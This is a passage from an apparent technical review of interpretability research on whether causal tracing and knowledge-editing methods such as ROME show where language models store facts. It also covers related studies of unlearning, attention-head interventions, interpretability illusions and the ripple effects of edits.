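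The regressions for constrained fine-tuning of a single layer show the same pattern in real data. On its own, the tracing effect explained 6.2% of the variance in the rewrite score, because edits tended to do better in layers with larger tracing effects. The choice of layer alone explained 75.6%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 75.8%. Tracing therefore predicted almost nothing beyond general differences between layers, which are also all that a comparison of averages can detect.

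### Scores near the ceiling

The figure of 94.7% is less informative than it looks, because almost all of the variance that "layer" explains must be the contrast between layer 28 and the other eight layers. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except layer 28, the last, so there was little variation among the others to explain. The regression errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32, close to the 0.31 that would result if every edit scored 1 at those eight layers and 0 at layer 28.

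Layer 28 is different because no attention module follows it to carry the edit to the end of the prompt. So the high R² for layer is mostly due to ROME being unable to work at this one layer of the nine. It isn't evidence that layer 6 is much better than layer 17.

This also makes the rewrite score a poor test of tracing, but the appendices contain better ones. The paraphrase score measures the same increase in probability on reworded prompts that keep the subject's name. For ROME, the edited layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in this score, leaving much for tracing to explain. Adding the tracing effect raised the total to 30.3%, so it explained about a thirtieth of the remaining variance. On the neighbourhood score, which is higher the less an edit changes the answers for similar subjects, the layer explained 1.1% and both variables together 1.5%. The layer predicts this score hardly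 better than the tracing effect does, and most of the variation must come from something else, such as the particular subjects. An overall score, the mean of all three, tended to be slightly lower where tracing effects were larger.

The ceiling therefore can't explain the negative result. Hase and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations:

- Information might be so spread out that every edit hits part of the fact. They picked out the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing still added only 0.2 points for the rewrite score.
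- The largest effect at any token might be the wrong measure for ROME, which edits at the last subject token. Using the effect at that token gave no positive correlation at any layer.
- The problem might lie in restoring activations or in the noise. They instead set MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero in a clean run, and the correlations were again close to zero.
- The result might be peculiar to one model or data set. It was similar for GPT-2 XL and for zsRE questions.

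The position of a single fact's peak depends on how many layers the experimenter restores together, because groups near either end of the network get cut off. With groups of ten, effects from layers 1 to 4 tend to appear at layer 5. The R² values were nearly the same with groups of five and ten, but an inexact measure of location would make any real relationship between tracing and edit success look weaker. Tracing each fact twice with different noise would help by showing how well the two results agree.

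The regressions also have no separate term for each fact. Some facts may be hard to edit at any layer. If these facts also tend to have large tracing effects, they could hide a tendency for each fact to be easiest to edit near the layer where its own tracing effect is largest. Comparing layers within each fact would test this directly, and the paraphrase score varies enough to make the comparison worthwhile.

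Finally, the experiment tests tracing only as a guide to which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues accept the earlier evidence for editing MLP weights at the last subject token. Both tracing and ROME also work through the subject of a fact, not its relation. *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports differences between the entity and relation perspectives, so the result may not hold for edits made through the relation.

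### Five editing problems

Tracing brings back the true answer when the name is noisy, while ROME replaces it when the name is intact, so Hase and colleagues looked for an editing problem that resembled tracing more closely. They compared five, which they illustrate with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

- *Error injection* is the usual task, in which the edited model should answer "Sweden".
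- *Tracing reversal* makes the model give whatever answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- *Fact erasure* lowers the probability of "Spain". They used 489 facts for this, since some true answers had too little probability to begin with.
- *Fact amplification* raises the probability of "Spain" further.
- *Fact forcing* makes the model answer "Spain" although the subject is noisy.

They tried each problem with ROME, MEMIT over five layers, and constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five. With the five-layer methods, an edit could cover exactly the layers that tracing had restored. The table gives the variance in the rewrite score explained by layer alone, and by layer and tracing together, for two of the methods:

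| Problem | ROME, layer | ROME, both | Fine-tuning five layers, layer | Fine-tuning five layers, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Tracing reversal | 0.294 | 0.310 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Fact erasure | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| Fact amplification | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.424 | 0.436 |
| Fact forcing | 0.422 | 0.425 | 0.634 | 0.666 |

Over all twenty combinations, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained, in fact forcing with five layers fine-tuned. Fine-tuning a single layer gave 2.7. The 3.2-point gain is statistically clear and amounts to about 9% of the variance that the choice of layer left unexplained. In this setting, many layers show a positive relationship between tracing effect and edit success. Still, someone editing the model would do better to ignore the trace and always use an early-to-middle layer.

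Hase and colleagues compared the five problems and attributed this small success to the noisy input. Error injection and amplification gave similar results, as did erasure and amplification, so neither the choice of target nor the direction of the change mattered. The successful case has little practical use, because people don't need models to answer questions about names that have been turned into noise. But it suggests that tracing effects partly describe how the network behaves when its input is corrupted, which would fit the differences Zhang and Nanda found between adding noise and replacing the name.

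The result for erasure is the most surprising of the five, because removing an old answer would seem to require finding it, even if a new one can be added almost anywhere. However, the rewrite score for erasure only measures whether the answer becomes less probable. An edit can make it less probable by blocking it on its way to the output, without removing the stored fact.

### Interchangeable layers

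These findings fit the conjecture that any middle MLP module could store any fact equally well, although they seem at first to count against Meng and colleagues. If the conjecture is true, an editor can write a new fact into layer 6 regardless of where the old one is stored, so edit success should be unrelated to the trace. Success at the traced layer would then not confirm that the fact was stored there before the edit.

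The fit is imperfect because ROME also reaches high rewrite scores at layers 1 and 25, far from the middle, so the scores would support a much broader claim than the conjecture makes. But ROME's search nearly guarantees a high rewrite score, so a high score is weak evidence that a layer is a natural place for facts. Hase and colleagues also doubt that layers could be so interchangeable, because arbitrarily swapping them badly damages a transformer. They cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues that Meng and colleagues had cited for the opposite point. Both may be right if only neighbouring layers can be swapped without much damage.

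### When the storage location is known

The lack of a relationship has two possible explanations. Tracing may fail to find where the model stores a fact, or it may find the right place but that place may not matter for editing. Researchers can't tell which explanation is correct in an ordinary model, because nobody knows where training put its facts. They can tell if they train new information into weights chosen in advance. The studies that do this concern *unlearning*, which means removing particular information from a trained model while keeping everything else.

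Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, first tested existing localisation methods on 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, a tenth of which the model had to forget. Each method chose 10% of the columns in the models' W_proj matrices, and unlearning could change only those. The score is the area under a curve that plots forgetting against retention as unlearning proceeds, so higher is better:

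| How the columns were chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

Random choice did best in both models. To rule out poor localisation methods as the explanation, Lee and colleagues first trained a model on the facts to be kept, using all its weights. They then trained the facts to be forgotten into only a random 10% of the columns. Finally, they ran unlearning either on those columns or on an equally large random set elsewhere.

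Knowing the right columns made no detectable difference. None of the sixteen comparisons, across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, had a p-value below 0.3. With only five random seeds per condition, the experiment couldn't rule out a small benefit, but the average difference in the area score never exceeded 0.018. An overly indirect unlearning objective doesn't explain the result either. When Lee and colleagues instead trained the MLP outputs in every layer to match those of the model that had never learnt the facts, the wrong columns could reproduce those outputs about as well as the right ones.

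In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) report an even sharper separation between where a fact is stored and where an edit works best. They also planted synthetic facts in known parameters, and their localisation score identified those parameters with an AUROC of 0.981. AUROC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen right location above a randomly chosen wrong one, so the localisation was nearly perfect. But intervening where the fact was stored worked better for only 17 of the 36 facts, about the rate expected by chance. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, gave the better result for 35. As in the work by Hase and colleagues, one fixed choice for every fact beat a choice based on where each fact was stored.

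The best weights to change also depended on the unlearning method. When Qian and colleagues selected equally many weights for two closely related methods, the selections shared only about a quarter of their weights (a Jaccard overlap of about 0.143). If storage alone determined the right place to intervene, the selections should have been much the same. Qian and colleagues therefore rank weights by the predicted effect of the planned update, including damage to other behaviour, rather than by how strongly the weights are associated with the fact.

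### Forgetting that lasts

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) present evidence for the opposite conclusion in *LACUNA*. They trained personal details of invented people, such as email addresses, into preselected weights of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups, three to be forgotten and three to be kept, and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights.

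They then tested three unlearning methods, including AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME and MEMIT, and measured whether each had mostly changed the weights that held the information. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored highest, with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. Yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" that could change only the right weights. Someone who looked only at the model's answers would again conclude that location hardly matters.

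The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the information. They trained each model briefly on other people's details, then asked it up to 200 times about each of 100 people whose details were supposed to have been removed. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, SimNPO somewhat more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex many. For phone numbers and driver's licences, though, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did.

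This suggests that location may matter for actually removing a fact even if it doesn't matter for changing the output. But the experiment favours the oracle in two ways. The facts about people to be kept were stored in their own weights, which the oracle couldn't change, whereas Lee and colleagues had trained the facts to be kept into all the weights, including those that held the facts to be forgotten. The oracle also used a different unlearning objective from the other three methods. Lee and colleagues tested their objective on an equally large set of wrong weights, and doing the same with the oracle's objective would show how much of its advantage comes from location.

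### Localisation by mechanism

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing but not about localisation in general. They fine-tuned selected parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and found that fine-tuning the parts chosen by causal tracing often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model. They instead looked for the layers where the model adds the fact to its representation of the subject. For facts about athletes, they trained simple classifiers to predict the athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the MLP modules in the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly.

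When Guo and colleagues edited these layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport, the models also gave the new sport in multiple-choice questions, a format the edits hadn't used. Editing these layers beat the other methods by more than 40% on this test. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the original answers when causal tracing had chosen which parts to edit, but only about 20% when the classifiers had. After the edits based on tracing, the true sport could also still be read almost perfectly from the early layers, which suggests that those edits changed how the model outputs the fact but left the fact itself in place.

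The facts about athletes involve only three sports, so it is easy to train a classifier and use it to choose which layers to edit. For CounterFact, Guo and colleagues had to choose the layers differently, by measuring how much each MLP module contributes through the components that later extract the answer. Edits to these layers again carried over best to multiple-choice questions. But retraining recovered almost nothing after edits by any method, so only the facts about athletes provide evidence on relearning.

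The findings of Guo and colleagues also conflict less with those of Hase and colleagues than they seem to. Hase and colleagues found it useless to trace each fact separately, but they never denied that some layers are better to edit than others. In the sports experiments, Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for all the athletes. They show that understanding the mechanism can help to choose good layers for a whole class of facts, and that the benefit is easiest to see in tests that try to recover the old answer.

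### Tracing as a guide to rules

Some newer editing methods still choose their layers by tracing. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies tracing to 200 rules from mathematics and physics. Each rule comes as a formula, a description in words and a worked example. For example, if an edit changes the formula for the geometric mean of *a* and *b* from √(ab) to √(a + b), the model should also give 5 as the geometric mean of 16 and 9.

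In GPT-J, the tracing effects peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions, and in layers 13 to 15 for worked examples. Two Qwen models showed almost the same separation, and in Llama 3 8B the peaks were at layers 7 to 9 and 15 to 16. Wang and colleagues therefore make one edit to the early layers for formulas and descriptions, and another to the middle layers for examples. Averaged over the four models, this approach beat the strongest competing method by 13.91 percentage points on applying the new rule to numbers and by 50.19 points on expressing it consistently in all three forms.

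The gains are large, but they don't show that choosing the traced layers caused them. The new method also edits formulas and descriptions together and changes two parts of the network, while the competing methods edited each form separately. Making the same pair of edits in other layers, or swapping the two groups of layers, would test whether tracing helped. The same question applies to the editing method by Liu and colleagues, which uses tracing to select attention and MLP layers and to divide the update between them. Both methods use traces averaged over many prompts, so even if the traced layers proved better, that would support tracing as a guide to editing a type of knowledge and wouldn't change the negative result for single facts.

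## Whether a successful edit shows where a fact was stored

If ROME changes a matrix and the model then places the Space Needle in Paris, this doesn't establish that the matrix held the old answer. Hase and colleagues cite 14 studies that check a claim about location in this way, by editing the suspected neurons, weights or directions and confirming that the model's behaviour changes as expected. They point out that this check doesn't show whether an edit elsewhere in the network could have produced the same change.

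A successful edit is strong evidence that a fact was stored at the edited location only if the edit would rarely succeed elsewhere. Suppose an edit works 95% of the time where the model stores the fact. If it works 5% of the time elsewhere, a success multiplies the odds that the fact was stored at the edited location by 19 (0.95/0.05). If it works 90% of the time elsewhere, a success multiplies those odds by only about 1.06 (0.95/0.90).

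To estimate how often an edit would succeed elsewhere, researchers need to try equally strong edits in other places, where the method has the same freedom to adjust to each place. ROME succeeded on the edited prompt at nearly every layer of GPT-J that Hase and colleagues tried, so this kind of success is almost no evidence that the fact was stored at any particular one of those layers.

### Truthfulness in 16 attention heads

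In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) show how a weak control can make a location look special. They started from *inference-time intervention* (ITI), a method for making a model's answers more truthful by changing the output of a few attention heads. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

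ITI chooses its heads by probing. For each of the 1,024 heads, it trains a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the head's 128 output numbers at the last token. It treats the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers as the location of truthfulness. Each time the model generates a token, ITI adds to each chosen head's output a multiple of the head's average output for true answers minus its average for false ones.

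Separate judge models rate the generated answers for informativeness as well as truthfulness, because a model could avoid all falsehoods by never committing to an answer. The main score is the product of the two average ratings. Wang and Veitch compared the 16 probed heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads, and the probed heads scored much higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Intervening on random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

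The comparison with random heads isn't a proper control, because the edits weren't equally strong. ITI uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate what to add to them. If a head's outputs barely differ between true and false answers, the calculated direction is mostly noise. The random heads may therefore have done badly because their edits were poor.

Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each location. They paired true with false answers to the same question, which gave 6,560 training pairs, and used a method called IPO that trains a model on preferences between two answers. For each pair it minimises

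( log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] − 1/(2τ) )²

where y⁺ is the true answer, y⁻ the false one, π the edited model's probability and π₀ the original model's. With the values of τ they used, from 0.1 to 0.5, training aims to multiply the odds of the true answer over the false one by between 2.7 and 148.

The edit itself is a rank-one change to the matrix that carries the heads' outputs into the residual stream. If o is the combined output of a layer's heads and W is that matrix, the edit adds

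(a · o) W b

to the residual stream. Training adjusts the vectors a and b. To confine the edit to certain heads, Wang and Veitch set the entries of b for all other heads to zero.

Without that restriction, the trained model was nearly perfect at combining truthfulness with informativeness, far better than ITI. Confining the edit to the 16 probed heads worked about as well, but confining it to the random heads from the earlier comparison often worked just as well. The success with the probed heads is therefore not strong evidence that truthfulness is located there. Their earlier advantage came mostly from how ITI calculates its edits.

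Editing sixteen heads might allow enough flexibility to produce any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them matched the unrestricted edit, and none of the five had a high probing accuracy. If the sample is representative, around 200 heads in the model would match it. The other 19 heads did less well, so the choice of head still matters, but probing doesn't identify which heads work well.

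The probed heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored from the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might be special for what the model "knows" but not for what it writes, though they caution that their results aren't rigorous evidence for this.

The single-head result is weaker than it sounds because the restriction applies to b but not to a, so the factor a · o can depend on all 32 heads in the layer. An edit that writes through one head can still use information from the others, including any probed heads. The experiment therefore shows that the change can be written in many places, but it gives less evidence about how many of them contain the information the change relies on.

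### How far this carries over to facts

ROME's edit is closer in form to the optimised edits than to ITI, because it also makes a rank-one change and optimises its new value for the chosen layer. If optimisation can make up for a poor location when the target is truthfulness, it might also do so when the target is a fact.

Wang and Veitch, however, targeted truthfulness rather than a single fact. Truthfulness is a general tendency, which they trained on thousands of answer pairs, and many heads might offer a way to influence it. A ROME edit has to single out one subject, and CounterFact tests whether it leaves similar subjects alone, but the score for truthful and informative answers includes no such test. The experiment therefore refutes the general rule that a successful edit reveals a location, but it can't show how often the rule fails for facts.

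At least one control experiment on facts favours localisation. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) describes a method that edits selected neurons instead of a whole matrix. Choosing the neurons at random reduced edit success and portability (how far the new fact carries over to related questions), though by varying amounts. Editing a few neurons allows much less freedom than editing all 6,400 columns of W_proj in GPT-2 XL, so location may matter more for small edits than for large ones. Editing more neurons can improve the update, but it also raises the risk of changing unrelated memories.

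### Overriding the old answer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed at a layer where tracing finds little of the fact because the edit overrides what the other layers contribute. Information about a subject accumulates in the residual stream over many layers, and a strong enough signal from one layer could outweigh the others' contributions.

This would work like the earlier hypothetical case of many small contributions towards "Seattle". Suppose eight MLP modules each raise the logit of "Seattle" by 0.5 relative to "Paris", and an edit to a ninth module raises the logit of "Paris" by 10 relative to "Seattle". The eight modules contribute a total of 4, so the logit of "Paris" ends up 6 higher, which gives it odds of about 400 to 1 over "Seattle". The edited module can come before or after the other eight. If it comes before them, its output may change theirs in ways that are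 hard to predict, but ROME's search already takes the later layers into account.

Hase and colleagues sum up the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They see the damage from swapping layers as a problem for this idea too, because it suggests that where a new fact enters the residual stream should matter.

The difficulty seems smaller for ROME than for swapped layers. A swapped matrix receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, and its outputs no longer suit the layers that follow. ROME leaves the matrix where it is and searches for an output that the following layers can use. ROME could therefore insert a new fact at many layers even if their existing weights aren't interchangeable.

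### Opening an unused pathway

Overriding explains how the model can give a new answer instead of the old one, but not how a layer that wasn't involved in recalling the fact can produce the new answer for the right subject. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by Makelov, Lange and Nanda proposes a mechanism in which an intervention can open a pathway through an MLP that the model doesn't normally use, similar to the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues constructed.

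Their toy network takes a number x and computes three hidden values,

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

and then the output

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so the output always equals the input. The value h₃ carries x to the output. The value h₁ also changes with x, but it is *disconnected*, because the output ignores it. The value h₂ is *dormant*: it could change the output, but it is 0 for every input.

Now suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5. Replacing h₃ changes the output to 5, as it should. Replacing only h₁ or only h₂ leaves the output at 1. But the experimenter can also patch along a direction that combines h₁ and h₂, the unit vector v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. This replaces only the part of the activation that lies along v:

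h + (v · h′ − v · h) v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

where h comes from the run on 1 and h′ from the run on 5. The output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, exactly as if v had carried the input. In fact h₁ supplied the difference between the two runs and h₂ supplied the influence on the output, and in normal operation the network never connects them.

Real MLP modules have many dimensions that could allow such a pathway. In GPT-2 XL, W_proj maps 6,400 numbers to 1,600, so at least 4,800 dimensions of the neuron pattern are disconnected from the module's output. To detect such a pathway, Makelov and colleagues remove the disconnected part of a direction and check whether patching along the remainder still works.

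They tried this on the name task in GPT-2 small, using a method called *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent. The direction was supposed to encode which of the two names comes first. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average:

| Where they patched | Direction found by DAS | Without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
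|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three name movers don't read from it. The residual stream direction passes the test. The MLP direction loses most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP activation doesn't help. DAS could find an even more effective direction in the MLP after Makelov and colleagues had replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding an effective direction there doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learnt.

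For facts about pairs such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, patching single directions in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers changed "Paris" to "Rome". The effect again disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, and patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

### The link to rank-one edits

To connect this with ROME, Makelov and colleagues compare what a rank-one edit and an intervention along one direction add to the MLP's output. For a neuron pattern x, they add

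rank-one edit: (b · x) a

intervention: −(v · x) W_proj v

In ROME, the column a and the row b make up the change to the matrix. For the intervention to imitate the edit, W_proj v must point in the same direction as a, and v · x must vary with x in nearly the same way as −b · x. Adding a disconnected vector to v changes v · x but not W_proj v, so many choices of v can meet the second requirement without affecting the first.

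Makelov and colleagues constructed such an intervention for edits from CounterFact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, it closely matched ROME in rewrite scores, in the neuron patterns it responded to and in how much it changed the MLP's output overall. Without its disconnected part, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. Since that part affects only how strongly the intervention responds to a given subject, the intervention must detect that the text is about the Space Needle almost entirely from differences that the original W_proj ignores.

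This helps explain how ROME could write a fact into a layer that had never stored it. Some differences in the neuron pattern between subjects have no effect on the output, and a rank-one edit can attach a new output to those differences. Makelov and colleagues don't consider this a fault in ROME, because an edit is supposed to change the model. They think it is a mistake to infer from an edit's success that the layer had stored the fact.

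The close match doesn't extend to layer 17, where Meng and colleagues made their main edits. The match is therefore better evidence about why ROME works in later layers than about what it does at the layer suggested by tracing. Makelov and colleagues also didn't test whether their interventions carry over to paraphrases.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first apply the test to h₃, the genuine carrier in the toy network. Moving along (0, −1, 2) doesn't change the output, because 2·(−1) + 1·2 = 0. The direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), therefore has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full effect, so the genuine carrier also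 counts as an illusion by this test.

The figure of a fifth is correct only if the remainder keeps its reduced length. The definition of patching along a direction requires rescaling the remainder to length 1, which gives the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the drop larger, but it does the opposite. Their conclusion about the toy network still holds, because the rescaled test also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The network has a single output number, so removing the disconnected part leaves every direction that affects the output pointing the same way. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, although it can in a real MLP with many outputs.

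Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden values makes the illusory direction the genuine one. They assume that MLP layers and attention heads are meaningful units that an explanation shouldn't mix freely. Wu and colleagues see the phenomenon as an ordinary feature of distributed representations, because a network's activations can have components in directions that later weights ignore.

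Wu and colleagues also doubt the experiments. In the name task, patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting the scores by nearly half is a large effect for one component, since several components usually share a signal. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got similar numbers, 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. Both sides therefore agree that this MLP carries little information about the order of the names.

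Wu and colleagues raise a more serious objection to the experiment on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues expect that many directions would pass such a test, but that most of them would fail on any other fact and explain nothing about how the model works.

ROME fits its new value to a single fact. If gradient descent can easily find some direction that produces one chosen answer, then finding one in a particular layer is weak evidence of what that layer did before the edit. This is a good reason not to treat such directions as explanations, and it further weakens the inference from a successful edit to where the fact was stored.

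### Planted information and deleted text

Editing is an unreliable test of a localisation method if edits also succeed in places where the fact isn't stored. Checking the method against a second localisation method doesn't help, because, as Boglioni and colleagues point out, this only measures whether the two methods agree. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tried two other tests in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*

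For the first, they planted information in known weights. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. None of their models had seen these things in training. For each sentence, they trained only a random selection of W_proj columns, spread over all layers, in a separate copy of the model until that copy had memorised the sentence. Each column belongs to one neuron, so a localisation method should pick out the neurons whose columns they trained.

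The table gives the percentage of planted neurons that each method found when Chang and colleagues had trained 0.1% of the columns and the method could name 0.1% of the neurons in each layer:

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 35.4 | 48.5 |
| Removing one neuron at a time | 14.3 | not reported |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8 | 29.3 |
| Size of activations | 7.5 | 34.0 |
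| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every method did far better than chance at finding the planted neurons. Hard Concrete and Slimming, which come from research on shrinking networks, look for a small set of neurons that together are enough for the model to reproduce the sentence. Removing neurons one at a time did much worse in GPT-2 XL. With 1% of the columns trained and 1% of the neurons picked, this method found only 4.1% of the planted neurons, while Hard Concrete found 29.7%. One would expect this gap if the planted neurons partly make up for each other when one is removed.

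The other test used text that the models had memorised during ordinary training, such as famous quotations and software licences. Nobody knows which weights hold these texts, so Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that each method selected and measured how much of the text the model could still reproduce. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected in Pythia 6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the tokens in the target text on average. But with every method, switching off the selected neurons also damaged the model's memory of other texts, so those neurons weren't specific to the target text.

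Chang and colleagues switched neurons off because this gives an experimenter so little freedom. An edit trained by gradient descent can write a new behaviour almost anywhere in a model, but switching off neurons unrelated to a text should leave the model able to reproduce it. A weak intervention can therefore be better evidence about location than a powerful one, though it still doesn't show whether the neurons contained the text or only helped the model retrieve it.

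These results show that methods can locate information in weights well enough to be useful. Even so, knowing the location often didn't help with unlearning in the studies by Lee and colleagues and by Qian and colleagues. The results don't test causal tracing, which wasn't among the five methods. Planted sentences may be easier to find than ordinary facts. As Boglioni and colleagues note, Chang and colleagues trained only the selected weights and didn't mix in ordinary text, whereas a model normally learns facts alongside everything else.

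### What generalisation and specificity add

The best defence of the original argument is that Meng and colleagues required a ROME edit to carry over to paraphrases and leave neighbouring subjects unchanged, as well as changing the answer. An edit that only forced the word "Paris" after one prompt would have failed. How well an edit met these requirements depended on the token and the layer. Hase and colleagues accept part of this defence, the evidence for editing MLP weights at the last subject token.

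These requirements rule out some explanations. ROME's scores on CounterFact show that the edited location receives information about the subject's identity and can affect the answer. Wang and Veitch showed less than this for their random heads.

But a layer could meet both conditions without having stored the old fact. Attention in the layers below could have assembled the subject's name, and several other MLP modules could recall the fact. An edit to this layer would then attach a new value to a distinctive key and override the output of those modules. It would pass the tests on paraphrases and neighbours for the same reasons as an edit where the fact was stored.

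The failure of edits at other tokens and layers doesn't show where a fact is stored either, because the architecture can explain those failures wherever the fact is. Edit success would be evidence of storage rather than mere access if it varied in a way that only storage predicts. For example, if a model stores different facts in different layers, editing a given layer should work better for the facts stored there. Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to look for this pattern and found almost no sign of it, although their test depends on tracing finding the right layer for each fact.

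## What else changes when a fact is edited

Meng and colleagues designed CounterFact to distinguish superficial changes in wording from deeper changes to a fact. Its tests cover paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, but a fact has many other consequences. If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France, and Paris would have a second famous tower, but the Space Needle's height would not change.

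A ROME edit might replace the old fact, so that the model uses the new one in all the ways it used the old. Or it might only link the subject's name to an output. The edited matrix would then add a vector that favours "Paris" whenever the model reads "Space Needle", and everything else the model has learnt would stay as it was. These two readings lead to different expectations:

| Prompt | If the edit replaces the fact | If it links the name to an output |
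|---|---|---|
| Reversed: "Famous towers in Paris include the" | "Space Needle" becomes likelier | no change, since the name isn't in the prompt |
| Implied: "The Space Needle is in the country of" | "France" | "France" only if the new vector happens to favour it |
| Another fact about the subject, such as its architect | no change | possible errors, since the vector is there too |
| Unrelated text after a mention of the subject | no change | possible drift towards "Paris" |

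Informal tests of ROME in 2022, mostly on GPT-2, gave results like those in the last column. After an edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux to English, the model answered "English" when the prompt contained her name, but "French" when the prompt described her through one of her films. An edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome had no visible effect on prompts that didn't name the tower; when asked about Rome, for example, the model wrote about the Colosseum. An edit that changed where cheese comes from didn't carry over to "fromage", though it sometimes changed the answer for cheddar or feta. After an edit moved the Louvre to Rome, a remark about the Louvre made the model say that Barack Obama came from Rome. The tests used a few hand-picked prompts and the results depended on the wording, so they show that these effects can occur but not how often they do.

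### Consequences one or two steps away

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, measured such consequences systematically. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains edits to recent facts, random facts and facts about popular subjects, each with about 19 to 27 test questions on average. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The questions then fall into six groups:

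- *Logical generalisation*: Carminowe's siblings should now include Prince.
- *Compositionality I*: the professions of Prince's siblings should include Carminowe's.
- *Compositionality II*: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should include Carminowe.
- *Subject aliasing*: the edit should also hold for "Prince Roger Nelson".
- *Preservation*: Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister.
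- *Relation specificity*: Prince's mother should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had succeeded, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 XL in four of the groups, averaged over the three kinds of fact:

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
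| Compositionality I | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Compositionality II | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Relation specificity | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the idea that an edit cleanly replaces one fact. The right answers in this group don't change, and the model answered all of these questions correctly before the edit, so an edit that changed only one fact would score 100. After editing with ROME, the model got more than 60% of them wrong. This fits how ROME works, because the new vector is also present in sentences about the subject's other properties.

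Aliases, by contrast, caused few problems, with scores of at least 86.8 in every setting, so the edit isn't tied to one exact string of words. An alias such as "Prince Roger Nelson" may well produce a key similar to the original name's, whereas a description such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records" doesn't end in the subject's name.

The subject's popularity also mattered. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 for logical generalisation with random facts but 5.5 with facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because many other facts depend on them.

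The models could often draw the right conclusions when the new fact was in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. With random facts, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 82.5 on average this way, compared with 48.7 after editing with ROME. An inability to reason about the new fact therefore can't explain most of ROME's failures.

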